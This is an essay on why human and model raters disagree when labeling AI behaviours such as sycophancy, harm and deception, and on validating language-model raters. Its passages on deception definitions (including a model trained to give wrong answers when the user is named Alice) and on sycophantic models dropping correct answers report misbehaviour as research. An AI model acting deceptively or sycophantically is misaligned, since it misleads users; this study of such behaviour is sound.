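Two careful raters can label the same reply differently without either being wrong. The reply may support two readings, the raters may set different thresholds for applying the label, or they may disagree about how a model should behave. Asking new raters to relabel a sample assumes that each item has a correct label, which may not be true in these cases.

### Four sources of disagreement

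Suppose a user writes, "I've quit my job to trade stocks full time," and the chatbot answers, "That takes courage." One rater labels the reply sycophantic and another doesn't. One of them may have made a mistake. The item may be ambiguous, because the right label depends on whether the user had just asked for a frank opinion. The raters may also have different standards. Perhaps one counts any praise for a risky plan as sycophantic, while the other counts only praise that replaces honest advice. Or they may have different values. Perhaps one thinks a chatbot should challenge risky plans, while the other thinks it should respect an adult's choice.

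| Source | If the same rater labels the item again | If more raters label it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label usually changes | One rater dissents, with no pattern across items | A second look |
| Ambiguous item | The label may change with the reading | Raters split on this item but not on clearer ones | The missing context |
| Different standards | The label stays the same | The same raters are stricter on all similar items | A rule in the codebook |
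| Different values | The label stays the same | The same raters split on all similar items and give opposing reasons | No rule, since raters can follow one and still reject it |

Having raters label the same material twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from random slips. If two raters disagree on 20 of 100 replies only because of slips, each should also contradict about 20 of their own labels on a second pass. If each contradicts only two, slips explain about two of the 20 disagreements. The raters who coded storytellers' ages nearly always repeated their own answers but often differed from each other, which suggests that they used different standards. The Swedish teachers repeated only a quarter of their own Bloom labels, so they had no settled standards that could explain their disagreements.

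Few researchers make this comparison. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how consistently raters repeated their own labels. They also describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay the raters. Withholding pay can't help if the instructions or the items caused the disagreement.

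Relabeling can't show whether raters differ in their standards or their values, because both are stable. Researchers can instead have raters swap rules. If each rater can reproduce the other's labels by following the other's rule, they agree about what the replies contain and differ only over which rule to use. Their reasons for preferring a rule may then show whether values are involved.

Raters can also classify their own disagreements, as they did for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments. They first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question after they corrected errors and counted cases where they accepted both answers as agreement. They classified most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, meaning that the other rater's interpretation was valid but not their own. People may be too willing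 to accept a colleague's answer once they have seen it, so these figures could overstate how much of the disagreement was only apparent.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used a pilot round of about 50 items to try to remove confusion about standards, then had five raters label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper cites as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

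### Contested constructs

People seem to disagree about some words however carefully they use them. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called these "essentially contested concepts". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes them as terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers disagree about how to use properly. More evidence doesn't end the dispute because the terms both describe and evaluate. People can also weigh a concept's several parts differently, and each side knows that others use the word in another way. Gallie expected the rivals to recognize a shared example of the concept.

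In a looser sense, a construct is contested when competent users disagree about its definition and not only about particular cases. Researchers can test for this by giving each meaning its own name. If that ends the argument, the users were measuring different things under one word. If they still argue over which meaning deserves the original name, the construct is contested.

Some apparent disagreement about harm arises because the labels describe different things. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts from four public datasets, then compared each prompt's existing label with a new label for each response. The two matched on only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, mainly because models often responded safely to prompts labeled malicious. The meaning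 of "malicious" also varied, from a harmful instruction in one dataset to a prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) in two others. Injections account for 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious. Separate labels for harmful instructions, prompt injections and unsafe responses would remove most of the conflict.

Two people agreed much better when they both judged only whether a response complied with a malicious intent. They matched on 92.6% of 1,050 pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. Their totals imply that, of the 78 pairs they disagreed on, only the first rater saw harm in 68 and only the second saw it in 10. Careless mistakes would probably have split more evenly, so the two seem to have had different standards. Standards also differ between organizations. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), research groups often use their own lists of safety categories, although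 one from the industry group MLCommons has become a common reference.

Sycophancy has even more definitions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it. Two are telling the model who the user is and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies it reviews measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that measure whether a model gives way over several turns or excessively validates how users want to see themselves.

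Even papers that cite the same source can define sycophancy differently. Rehani and colleagues cite an influential paper by Sharma and colleagues for the definition of sycophancy as matching a user's beliefs instead of telling the truth. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites the same paper but counts agreement with a user's opinion as sycophancy whether or not the opinion is accurate. The table applies four definitions to some invented cases.

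| What happens | Agrees with the user, accurate or not | Puts the user's belief above the truth | Changes its answer when challenged | Validates the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a fact correctly, and the model agrees | Yes | No | No | No |
| The user objects without evidence, and the model drops a correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user objects with good evidence, and the model corrects itself | Yes | No | Yes | No |
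| The user asks if it was fine to skip a friend's wedding, and the model says it was | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |

*BASIL* (2025) raises the third case, a problem for tests that count changed answers. If the user's message contains real evidence, changing the answer is reasonable.

Definitions can also leave out common cases. In one condition of a steering experiment in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one model rater labeled 6.67% of the responses sycophantic and another labeled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. They seemed to differ over noncommittal replies. A codebook rule could settle whether a reply must refute a false claim or only avoid endorsing it. The same experiment also contains errors that such a rule wouldn't fix. One model rater gave contradictory labels to 11.6% of answers to factual questions, judging them both correct and an endorsement of the misconception.

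Batzner and colleagues recommend terms like "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure human perception. This would separate some of the meanings, but people could still disagree about how much a chatbot should validate someone who wants comfort.

Definitions of deception differ mainly over intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They exclude conditioned responses, such as wrong answers from a model trained to give them whenever the user is called Alice, and think it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also requires intent and imagines a program that flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another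 to determine whether it admits this. The program trades and hides it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth, and includes unintentional deception. If a model selling a house mistakenly says the house has a garage, the statement counts as deceptive under this measure, but Smith and colleagues would not call it strategic deception. Abdulhai and colleagues report deceptive behavior in about 26% of dialogue turns, a figure that is not comparable with rates from studies that require intent.

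Giving the broad and narrow definitions separate names would settle much of this dispute too. Shkolnikov accepts that a broad definition is useful for classifying risks, and objects only to using it to explain why a model misled someone. But a narrower definition doesn't make labeling easy, because a transcript often doesn't show what the model believed or was trying to do. Two raters can agree on the definition of strategic deception and still disagree about an ambiguous transcript.

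### Psychiatrists rating AI responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) that experts can disagree because of their values even after training. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practicing on separate examples. They then rated 360 responses that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written to invented mental health messages. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

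| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

These rows include the highest and lowest figures, so agreement was poor on every factor. It was also worse for some of the most serious cases. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about attention deficit disorder.

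The negative alpha for the boundaries factor, which concerns how clearly a response states the AI's limits, can be explained by Expert C usually scoring lower than Expert A. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Expert A used 3, 4 and 5. A constant gap is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be about −1. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that one expert scored high where others scored low. But Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A scored 4, and to 169 of the other 190, so the two weren't ranking the responses in opposite orders.

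In interviews after the ratings, Expert C said that a response earned a high score only if it reminded users that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More broadly, Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances.

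Jafari and colleagues conclude that the split reflects coherent clinical philosophies, and give three reasons why adjudication would not resolve it. First, the experts had already practiced together, and further discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgment. Second, agreement would require an expert to give up a defensible philosophy. Third, there may be no correct answer ("There's no blood test for a good response," as Expert B put it).

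The evidence for different standards is strong on boundaries, where one strict rule explains nearly all of Expert C's scores. The wider claim about philosophies is less secure because each philosophy has only one representative. Personal habits could produce the same pattern, and the experts may have rationalized their scores afterward. No expert rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from slips. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but they interpret Expert C's harm scores, which averaged above 4.7, to mean that this expert saw great potential for harm. If 5 did mean best, Expert C considered the responses safe, which doesn't fit a uniformly strict rater.

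The boundaries example also shows how to separate a standard from a value. All three experts could probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI and not a professional, but they might still disagree about whether it should.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

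Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often the same person gives conflicting scores on similar prompts in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful prompts are. They used a language model to identify the similar prompts, and counted scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart on scales that go up to 100. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

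Similar prompts may deserve different scores. PRISM raters score replies, and two replies to the same prompt can differ in quality. Of 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical replies. In PluriHarms, the researchers expected different scores for four of the seven prompt pairs. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 conflicts they counted, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as expected.

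It is also unclear whether the PRISM median of 56.4% comes from the main analysis, where only 136 of the 683 pairs (20%) conflicted. It may come from a much larger set in the appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs conflicted.

The three PluriHarms pairs that make the same request in different words are a fairer test. A rater's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Such inconsistencies are hard to explain by a rater's values, though earlier parts of the conversation may have influenced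 some of the PRISM scores. The PRISM cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps.

Removing inconsistent raters can shift the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only those raters would make the labels stricter. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't test whether filtering produces a better model.

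### How much a majority of five reveals

Panels of five can reach different majorities even if every rater has a settled opinion. Suppose 60% of a population would call a reply harmful and 40% would not. Five randomly chosen raters will produce a "harmful" majority if at least three of them say yes:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The panel therefore labels the reply harmful about 68% of the time. Two such panels give the same label, whether harmful or not, about 57% of the time (0.683² + 0.317²).

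| Raters on each panel | Panel says "harmful" | Two panels match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

When a question has a right answer and raters sometimes make slips, a larger panel is more likely to find that answer. When raters disagree without anyone being in error, a larger panel only identifies the majority view more reliably. If 60% of the population would label an item "harmful", the majority of a 101-person panel will nearly always choose that label, but the other 40% of the population are not mistaken.

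The split also affects what a steering vector represents. Suppose 60% of raters follow one standard and 40% another, and labels from each group alone would give the vectors v₁ and v₂. If each standard marks half of the items positive, majority labels from random panels of five will give, on average,

0.68v₁ + 0.32v₂

This vector mixes the two standards in proportions that depend on the panel's size, and neither group would recognize it as the behavior they meant.

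### Ways to combine labels

Majority vote works best when most disagreements are accidental errors. It takes little work, anyone can check it, and it gives each item a single label that a probe or an evaluation can use. But it hides the size of the minority and discards any reason the minority had for its labels.

Picking one winner from several responses can discard others that most raters accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether responses to local questions were acceptable. They give the example of when the country became independent, which could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

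Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and historical perspectives, but the percentage alone doesn't show that. Raters accepted 65% of responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result does show that a rater who has to pick a winner may reject a response they find acceptable. Asking about each response separately avoids this.

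Expert adjudication works best when a right answer exists but takes knowledge or care to find. A doctor can settle whether a reply gives a dangerous dose, and whoever wrote a codebook can say which rule covers an unusual case. Experts have no special knowledge that settles how cautious a chatbot should be. On that question, the adjudicator may be choosing between philosophies, and a single final label can hide that choice.

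Keeping the full distribution means recording that 60% of raters said yes, not just "yes". *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for this approach when a text supports several readings, because the split is then information about the text. A distribution can also lead to better decisions. Suppose a filter's designers think that letting through a reply the user finds harmful is four times as bad as blocking one the user finds harmless. If a share p of users would find a reply harmful, the designers should block it when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. They should therefore block a reply that 40% of users would find harmful, although a majority vote would label it harmless.

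Estimating the share of people who would choose a label takes many raters. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 100 raters still has a standard error of 5. The distribution of labels also includes careless mistakes and made-up opinions along with considered ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modeling disagreement, therefore distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn.

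Modeling groups of raters separately is most useful when raters follow a few stable standards and the developer knows which one suits the users. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before they begin, so that a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach fits its work. Choosing a standard is harder for a general chatbot, because it may be unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious.

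Members of the same group can also disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of young Malay respondents supported continued privileges for the country's Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), so about a quarter did not. A model of "the Malay view" would omit this minority's view, much as a national majority vote would. Grouping raters by the standard they say they use, instead of by ethnicity, avoids some of this problem but leaves fewer raters in each group.

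### One decision and narrower definitions

A deployed system has to act even when annotators disagree. A filter blocks a reply or lets it through, and a developer adds a steering vector or leaves it out. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were ambiguous but still needed one label for the next stage of their work. Keeping the full distribution of labels moves this decision to whoever sets the cutoff, which is an improvement if that person knows the consequences of each kind of mistake.

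A narrower definition can remove disagreement before labeling starts. For example, a codebook can have raters judge whether the model withdrew a correct answer after the user objected without giving new evidence, instead of whether the reply is sycophantic. Raters may agree that the model did this even if they disagree about how sycophantic the reply is.

Some evidence suggests that this approach helps. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) splits sycophancy into three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the answer gets worse as a result. Three raters independently labeled 48 interactions, and pairs of raters agreed on 86.1% of the final classifications, with an alpha of 0.67. They agreed most on whether the answer got worse (0.72), although that condition requires the most evaluation, and least on whether the user had given a cue (0.46). But two of the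 three raters coauthored the paper, and nobody labeled the same interactions with a broader definition for comparison.

Specific rules do less to help raters agree on severity. For *FIGS* (2026), trained raters used a list of rules to score sycophancy in conversations on a four-point scale. They chose the same score only 53–55% of the time, though 91.9% of their scores were within one point. When they agreed on the score, they largely agreed on which rules the model had broken.

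A company can also set one definition for each use. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a model that checks conversations against rules the user supplies. A bank and a mental health service could therefore apply different standards without pooling their raters' opinions.

A narrower definition can miss related behavior, since a model can stop withdrawing correct answers and still flatter every business plan it is given. It also doesn't resolve a disagreement about values, because someone still has to decide which behavior deserves a label. But they can make that decision once and publish it in the codebook, where others can challenge it. With a vague definition, each rater decides again on every item, and people using the labels can't see how.

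## Language models as raters

Steering researchers often use a language model to apply a published definition of a behavior. The model may label the contrasting examples used to build a steering vector, where a mistake changes the vector. It may also score the steered model's replies, where a mistake changes the reported result. If the same model does both, its mistakes can make a faulty vector look successful.

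### Writing the examples

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a language model to check examples of traits such as sycophancy. The researchers wrote five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In one pair, the first Alex drops every opinion as soon as someone disagrees, and the second prides himself on honesty. They combined each description with 20 situations, such as a friend asking whether a business idea is brilliant, and had the model under study continue each combination ten times. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A continuation had to score above 50 on both to count as an example of sycophancy. The label therefore comes from the description the model was given, and the rater removes continuations that didn't follow it.

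The practice goes back at least to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had one model write statements that someone with a given trait would or would not agree with, and used another to filter out statements whose labels looked doubtful. Crowdworkers who checked examples from the resulting 154 datasets agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Agreement was high partly because the filter left mostly clear cases. The crowdworkers also judged only whether a statement fits a trait, so their agreement doesn't show that a model that endorses the statement will act that way. Steering studies, including the one by Anderson and colleagues, still take questions from this collection.

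Filtering with a model rater doesn't remove every mislabeled response. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people read 100 responses without knowing which end of a personality scale the prompt had asked for. Among the responses that the model rater would have kept, they agreed with the intended label for 79%, found 15% ambiguous and chose the opposite label for 6%. If these errors are random and the ambiguous responses lie halfway between the two ends, a steering vector built from such examples keeps its direction and 73% of its length (0.79 − 0.06). If the errors follow a feature such as politeness, the vector will turn toward that feature.

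### Scoring the outputs

To score outputs, researchers write a rubric (a short codebook), put it in the prompt and ask the model rater for a number. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used a separate rubric for each of 50 behaviors, from sycophancy to talking like a pirate, and asked GPT-4.1 for a score between 0 and 100. They averaged the scores among its 20 most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, instead of taking only the most likely one. If GPT-4.1 gives a 60% probability to 80, 30% to 70 and 10% to 90, the final score is 78.

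They treated an item as missing if the rater's output indicated a refusal or if the rater assigned less than a quarter of its probability to numbers. This choice can change a result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and its other replies average 70 for malice. The reported score is then 70, but it would be 42 if each refusal counted as zero.

Steering can also produce text that is hard to rate. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted models. Hallucination scores were also more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, though some of that difference may come from incoherent text rather than confident false claims. Bas and Novak warn that GPT-4.1 might score exaggerated behavior higher than subtler examples, but they report no human check of how often this happened.

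In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model rate itself on a personality questionnaire while the steering vector was active. They also used model-generated personality scores to choose the examples for building the vector. They acknowledge that a higher questionnaire score shows only that the model reports a trait more strongly, not that people would notice the trait in its replies.

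### What the human checks show

Researchers validate model raters by having people score a sample of the same outputs, but the size and difficulty of the sample vary widely. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits without collecting human scores for the outputs. They compared their model rater, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found that the two raters' scores changed similarly as steering strength increased. They chose GPT-4.1-mini because Chen and colleagues (2025) had validated it against human ratings in the original persona vectors paper. The comparison therefore links gpt-oss-20b's scores to human judgment only indirectly, and the other 50 traits had no such check.

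Other researchers did collect human labels. *PERSONA* (2026) and *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compare people's scores for personality traits with those of GPT-4.1-mini. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) uses human labels for several tasks, including detecting refusals. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) has people choose the more satisfying of two conversations.

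| Work | Items that people checked | Agreement with the model rater |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Persona Vectors* | 120 comparisons by one person, 190 by another | 91% for each person |
| *PERSONA* | 200 responses, three experts | Average correlation 0.91 |
| *Extracting Persona Subspaces* | 120 responses, two people | 79% on average |
| *Persistent Personas?* | 250 items, one of the authors | Kappa from 0.12 to 0.96 where reported |
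| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | 175 pairs of conversations, two people per pair | 59%, kappa 0.34 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | Rank correlation 0.86 for the best model rater |
| Bas and Novak, Zeng and colleagues, Zai and colleagues | None | None |

These figures are not comparable, because some samples were much easier than others. The 91% comes from pairs in which the model rater had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Suppose a person's score for each text differs from the model's by a random error with a standard deviation of 25 points. The person and the model will rank a pair the same way about 92% of the time if the model's scores are 50 points apart, but only 61% of the time if they are 10 apart. The check shows that GPT-4.1-mini can distinguish strong sycophancy from almost none. It provides little evidence about texts that score near 50, which is the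 filter's cutoff for training examples.

A correlation also tends to be higher when the sample includes many extreme cases. The *PERSONA* sample was designed to cover the full range of trait expression, so its correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it would be for ordinary replies. Raters can also correlate highly while using the scale differently. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which scores how people work with AI systems, found that models and people often ranked users similarly but gave them different scores. It concludes that models can score only some of its traits reliably.

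*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of 300 replies with the combined ratings of several model raters. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the trait closest to sycophancy. The researchers deliberately included replies that the model raters had scored low, medium and high, which should have made agreement easier. Agreement improved when they averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, so the raters may be more useful for comparing models than for labeling single replies, which is what a steering vector requires.

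*Tracing Persona Vectors* also tests whether the labels matter at all. The researchers randomly reversed half the labels, rebuilt the vector and applied it at the same strength. Its effect stayed close to zero, while the original vector's effect was three to ten times as large. This is good evidence that the labels contain a pattern, but labels from a model that mistakes flattery for sycophancy would pass the same test, because shuffling them would also destroy their pattern.

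### Two models coding steered feedback

A second model rater can reveal problems that can be missed with only one. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) describes steering a small model's feedback on C++ programs toward each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. A language model wrote the programming questions, answers and feedback used for training, so the original label was the level it had been told to use. GPT-4o and Claude then classified the steered feedback. The paper reports no human check of the training data or the classifications.

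GPT-4o rated 25.4% of the best method's feedback at the intended level, and Claude rated 27.1% of it there. With six levels, a method that ignored the target would average 16.7%, and one of the tested methods scored almost exactly that. Both raters ranked the same method first, which makes the comparison between methods more credible than one rater's result would be, but the steering usually missed its target.

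The raters disagreed much more about feedback that an ordinary steering vector had pushed toward Remember. The table shows how they classified it.

| Level assigned | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Understand | 51.8% | 5.5% |
| Apply | 0% | 0% |
| Analyze | 36.4% | 80.2% |
| Evaluate | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Create | 0% | 0% |

These totals imply that the raters gave different labels to at least 47% of the feedback, which is half the sum of the differences between the two columns. Similar totals would not show that the raters agreed, since they could use each level equally often but on different items. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas do not report item-by-item agreement.

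The written explanations in their examples suggest one reason for disagreement. One comment is labeled Apply because it asks the student to try another approach, while another is labeled Evaluate because it assesses the student's code. The first label describes what the student has to do, and the second describes what the feedback does. A person following the same definitions could make this mistake too, so the codebook needs to specify whose thinking the label describes.

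### Models coding Bloom levels across datasets

Models agree better with existing labels when they classify exam questions. Faraji and colleagues added each dataset's typical verbs to GPT-5's prompt, along with up to ten examples of each level that two experienced teachers had chosen. This raised its F1 scores on their five datasets from 0.71–0.76 to 0.76–0.84. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini scored only 0.03 lower on average.

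The gain could be slightly inflated. GPT-5 classified every question in each dataset, apparently including the examples in its prompt, which could number as many as 60 in a dataset of 126 questions. Repeated examples can't explain most of the gain, though, because it was just as large in the largest datasets, which have over a thousand questions. Some of the answers may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since the datasets have been in use for years.

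The model may have improved by learning to recognize complexity, which would make the new scores more valid. It may instead have learned which verbs a particular teacher associates with Analyze, which would make it better at reproducing that teacher's habits. That may be what an instructor needs to sort a question bank consistently, and Faraji and colleagues built a tool in which instructors supply their own examples. Reproducing one teacher's habits is less useful for a researcher who wants a general measure of cognitive complexity.

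Accuracy has an ambiguous meaning when the reference labels contain mistakes. Suppose the reference is right for 80% of questions and the model for 90%, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to land on any of the five wrong levels. They will match on

0.80 × 0.90 + (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ 5 = 0.724

or about 72% of the questions. The result is the same if the reference is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. A score of 72% therefore can't show which of them is better. When a question has two defensible levels, neither may be wrong.

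To help determine whether the model or the reference is wrong when their labels differ, researchers could show new raters each disputed question with both labels in random order, without revealing which came from the model. If the raters prefer the model's label for 55 of 100 questions, the reference label for 30 and neither for 15, many of the model's apparent errors are probably mistakes in the reference. If their choices divide according to different codebook rules, a single accuracy figure is the wrong summary.

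### Why models agree with one another

Language models often agree with each other more than people do, but this alone is not a reason to trust them. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared how three PhD students and six language models chose the better answer in 300 pairs of answers in Chinese.

| Raters compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
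| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Part of the gap may come from the procedure. The students could call a tie. The models scored both answers on four qualities, once in each order because order can bias their scores, and the answer with the higher average won. Exact ties between averages are presumably rare, so the models had fewer ways to disagree.

A shared bias could also produce this much agreement. Suppose each model picks the longer answer in all but a random 4% of pairs. Two models will then agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92% of pairs, whether or not the longer answer is better. If it is better in 70% of pairs, each model will be right only 68% of the time. Models trained on similar text, and sometimes on each other's output, could easily share such biases. Averaging over more of these models would not remove an error they share.

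A more favorable explanation for Jin and colleagues' results is that the models may have made fewer mistakes than the people, perhaps with a few in common. Ignoring ties, the average agreement between two models and between two people is what you would expect if the models were right 96% of the time, the people were right 88% of the time, and all errors were independent. A person and a model would then agree on about 85% of pairs, close to the observed 83%. But the students could also share a taste for long answers, in which case even agreement between people and models would overstate validity. Testing for this requires pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better.

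### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model rater's tendency to favor its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found this in a study of summaries. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more strongly.

A model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's in 50% of pairs. If A as a rater chooses its own answers in 60% of pairs and B chooses A's in 45%, then A favors itself by 10 points relative to people, and B by 5. Without the human comparison, you could tell only that the two models' ratings differ by 15 points.

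The design of an experiment determines how much a model's preference for its own answers can bias the labels. Jin and colleagues always included GPT-4's answer among the five they kept for each prompt, and used GPT-4's preferences as the final labels. GPT-4 was therefore comparing its own answer with another model's in four of the ten possible pairs for each prompt. If it favored its own answers, that bias entered the preference data. They later scored the trained models with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which makes the evaluation less dependent on one company's models but doesn't change the training labels.

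To avoid self-preference, Zeng and colleagues compared their two raters on replies from a third model. But in the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b rated its own replies as well as those of Qwen3 8B. They classified a trait as a model's natural default if the model's unsteered replies scored at least 70 for that trait. Of the 19 general traits, seven were defaults for gpt-oss-20b and three for Qwen3 8B. The models may really differ, but gpt-oss-20b could also give a trait a higher score when it appears in its own style. Having Qwen3 8B rate both sets of replies would help separate the two explanations.

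Adding a second rater from another company is a sensible precaution. *PERSONA* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check GPT-4.1-mini and reports that the two were equally reliable. This makes favoritism toward one company's models a less likely explanation for the results, but both raters could still apply the same wrong criteria for a trait.

### Validating a model when people disagree

If people disagree for good reasons, no model can match all of them. In *Persistent Personas?*, for example, the person and the model often chose different answers in the setting where kappa was only 0.12, because two or more answers were equally acceptable. Asking the person to mark every acceptable answer, instead of the best one, would have separated these cases from real mistakes.

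*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether the model represents a group of human annotators at least as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people who have labeled the same items. The researchers leave out one person, then check for each item whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the labels of the others.

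Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each labeled the same 100 replies, and the researchers compare how well Ana and the model each match Ben and Carla. The two tie on 70 replies, the model does better on 18, and Ana does better on 12. Counting ties for both, the model scores 88% and Ana 82%. Because a model is cheaper, the researchers may let it score slightly worse than a person, say by 10 points. The model then passes if a statistical test shows that its score is above 72%, Ana's score minus the allowance, and here it passes comfortably. The researchers repeat the comparison with Ben and then Carla in Ana's place, and consider the model an acceptable replacement if it passes for at least half the people.

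The same comparison, without the statistical test, gives opposite results for two of the datasets above. In Jin and colleagues' data, whichever of the three students was left out, GPT-4 agreed with the other two more often than that student did (86% against 78%, 81% against 79%, and 84% against 78%). In *Extracting Persona Subspaces*, the two people agreed with each other 95% of the time and with the model only 79% of the time. The paper presents this as support for the model rater, but either person would have been a much better substitute for the other than the model was.

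The test still favors the majority. Suppose Ana and Ben count any praise for a risky plan as sycophantic, while Carla counts only praise that replaces honest advice. A model that follows Ana and Ben's rule will easily beat Carla and do about as well as Ana or Ben, so it passes for all three even though its labels don't represent Carla's standard. When researchers know there are two standards, they can write a prompt for each and validate the model separately against the people who hold that standard.

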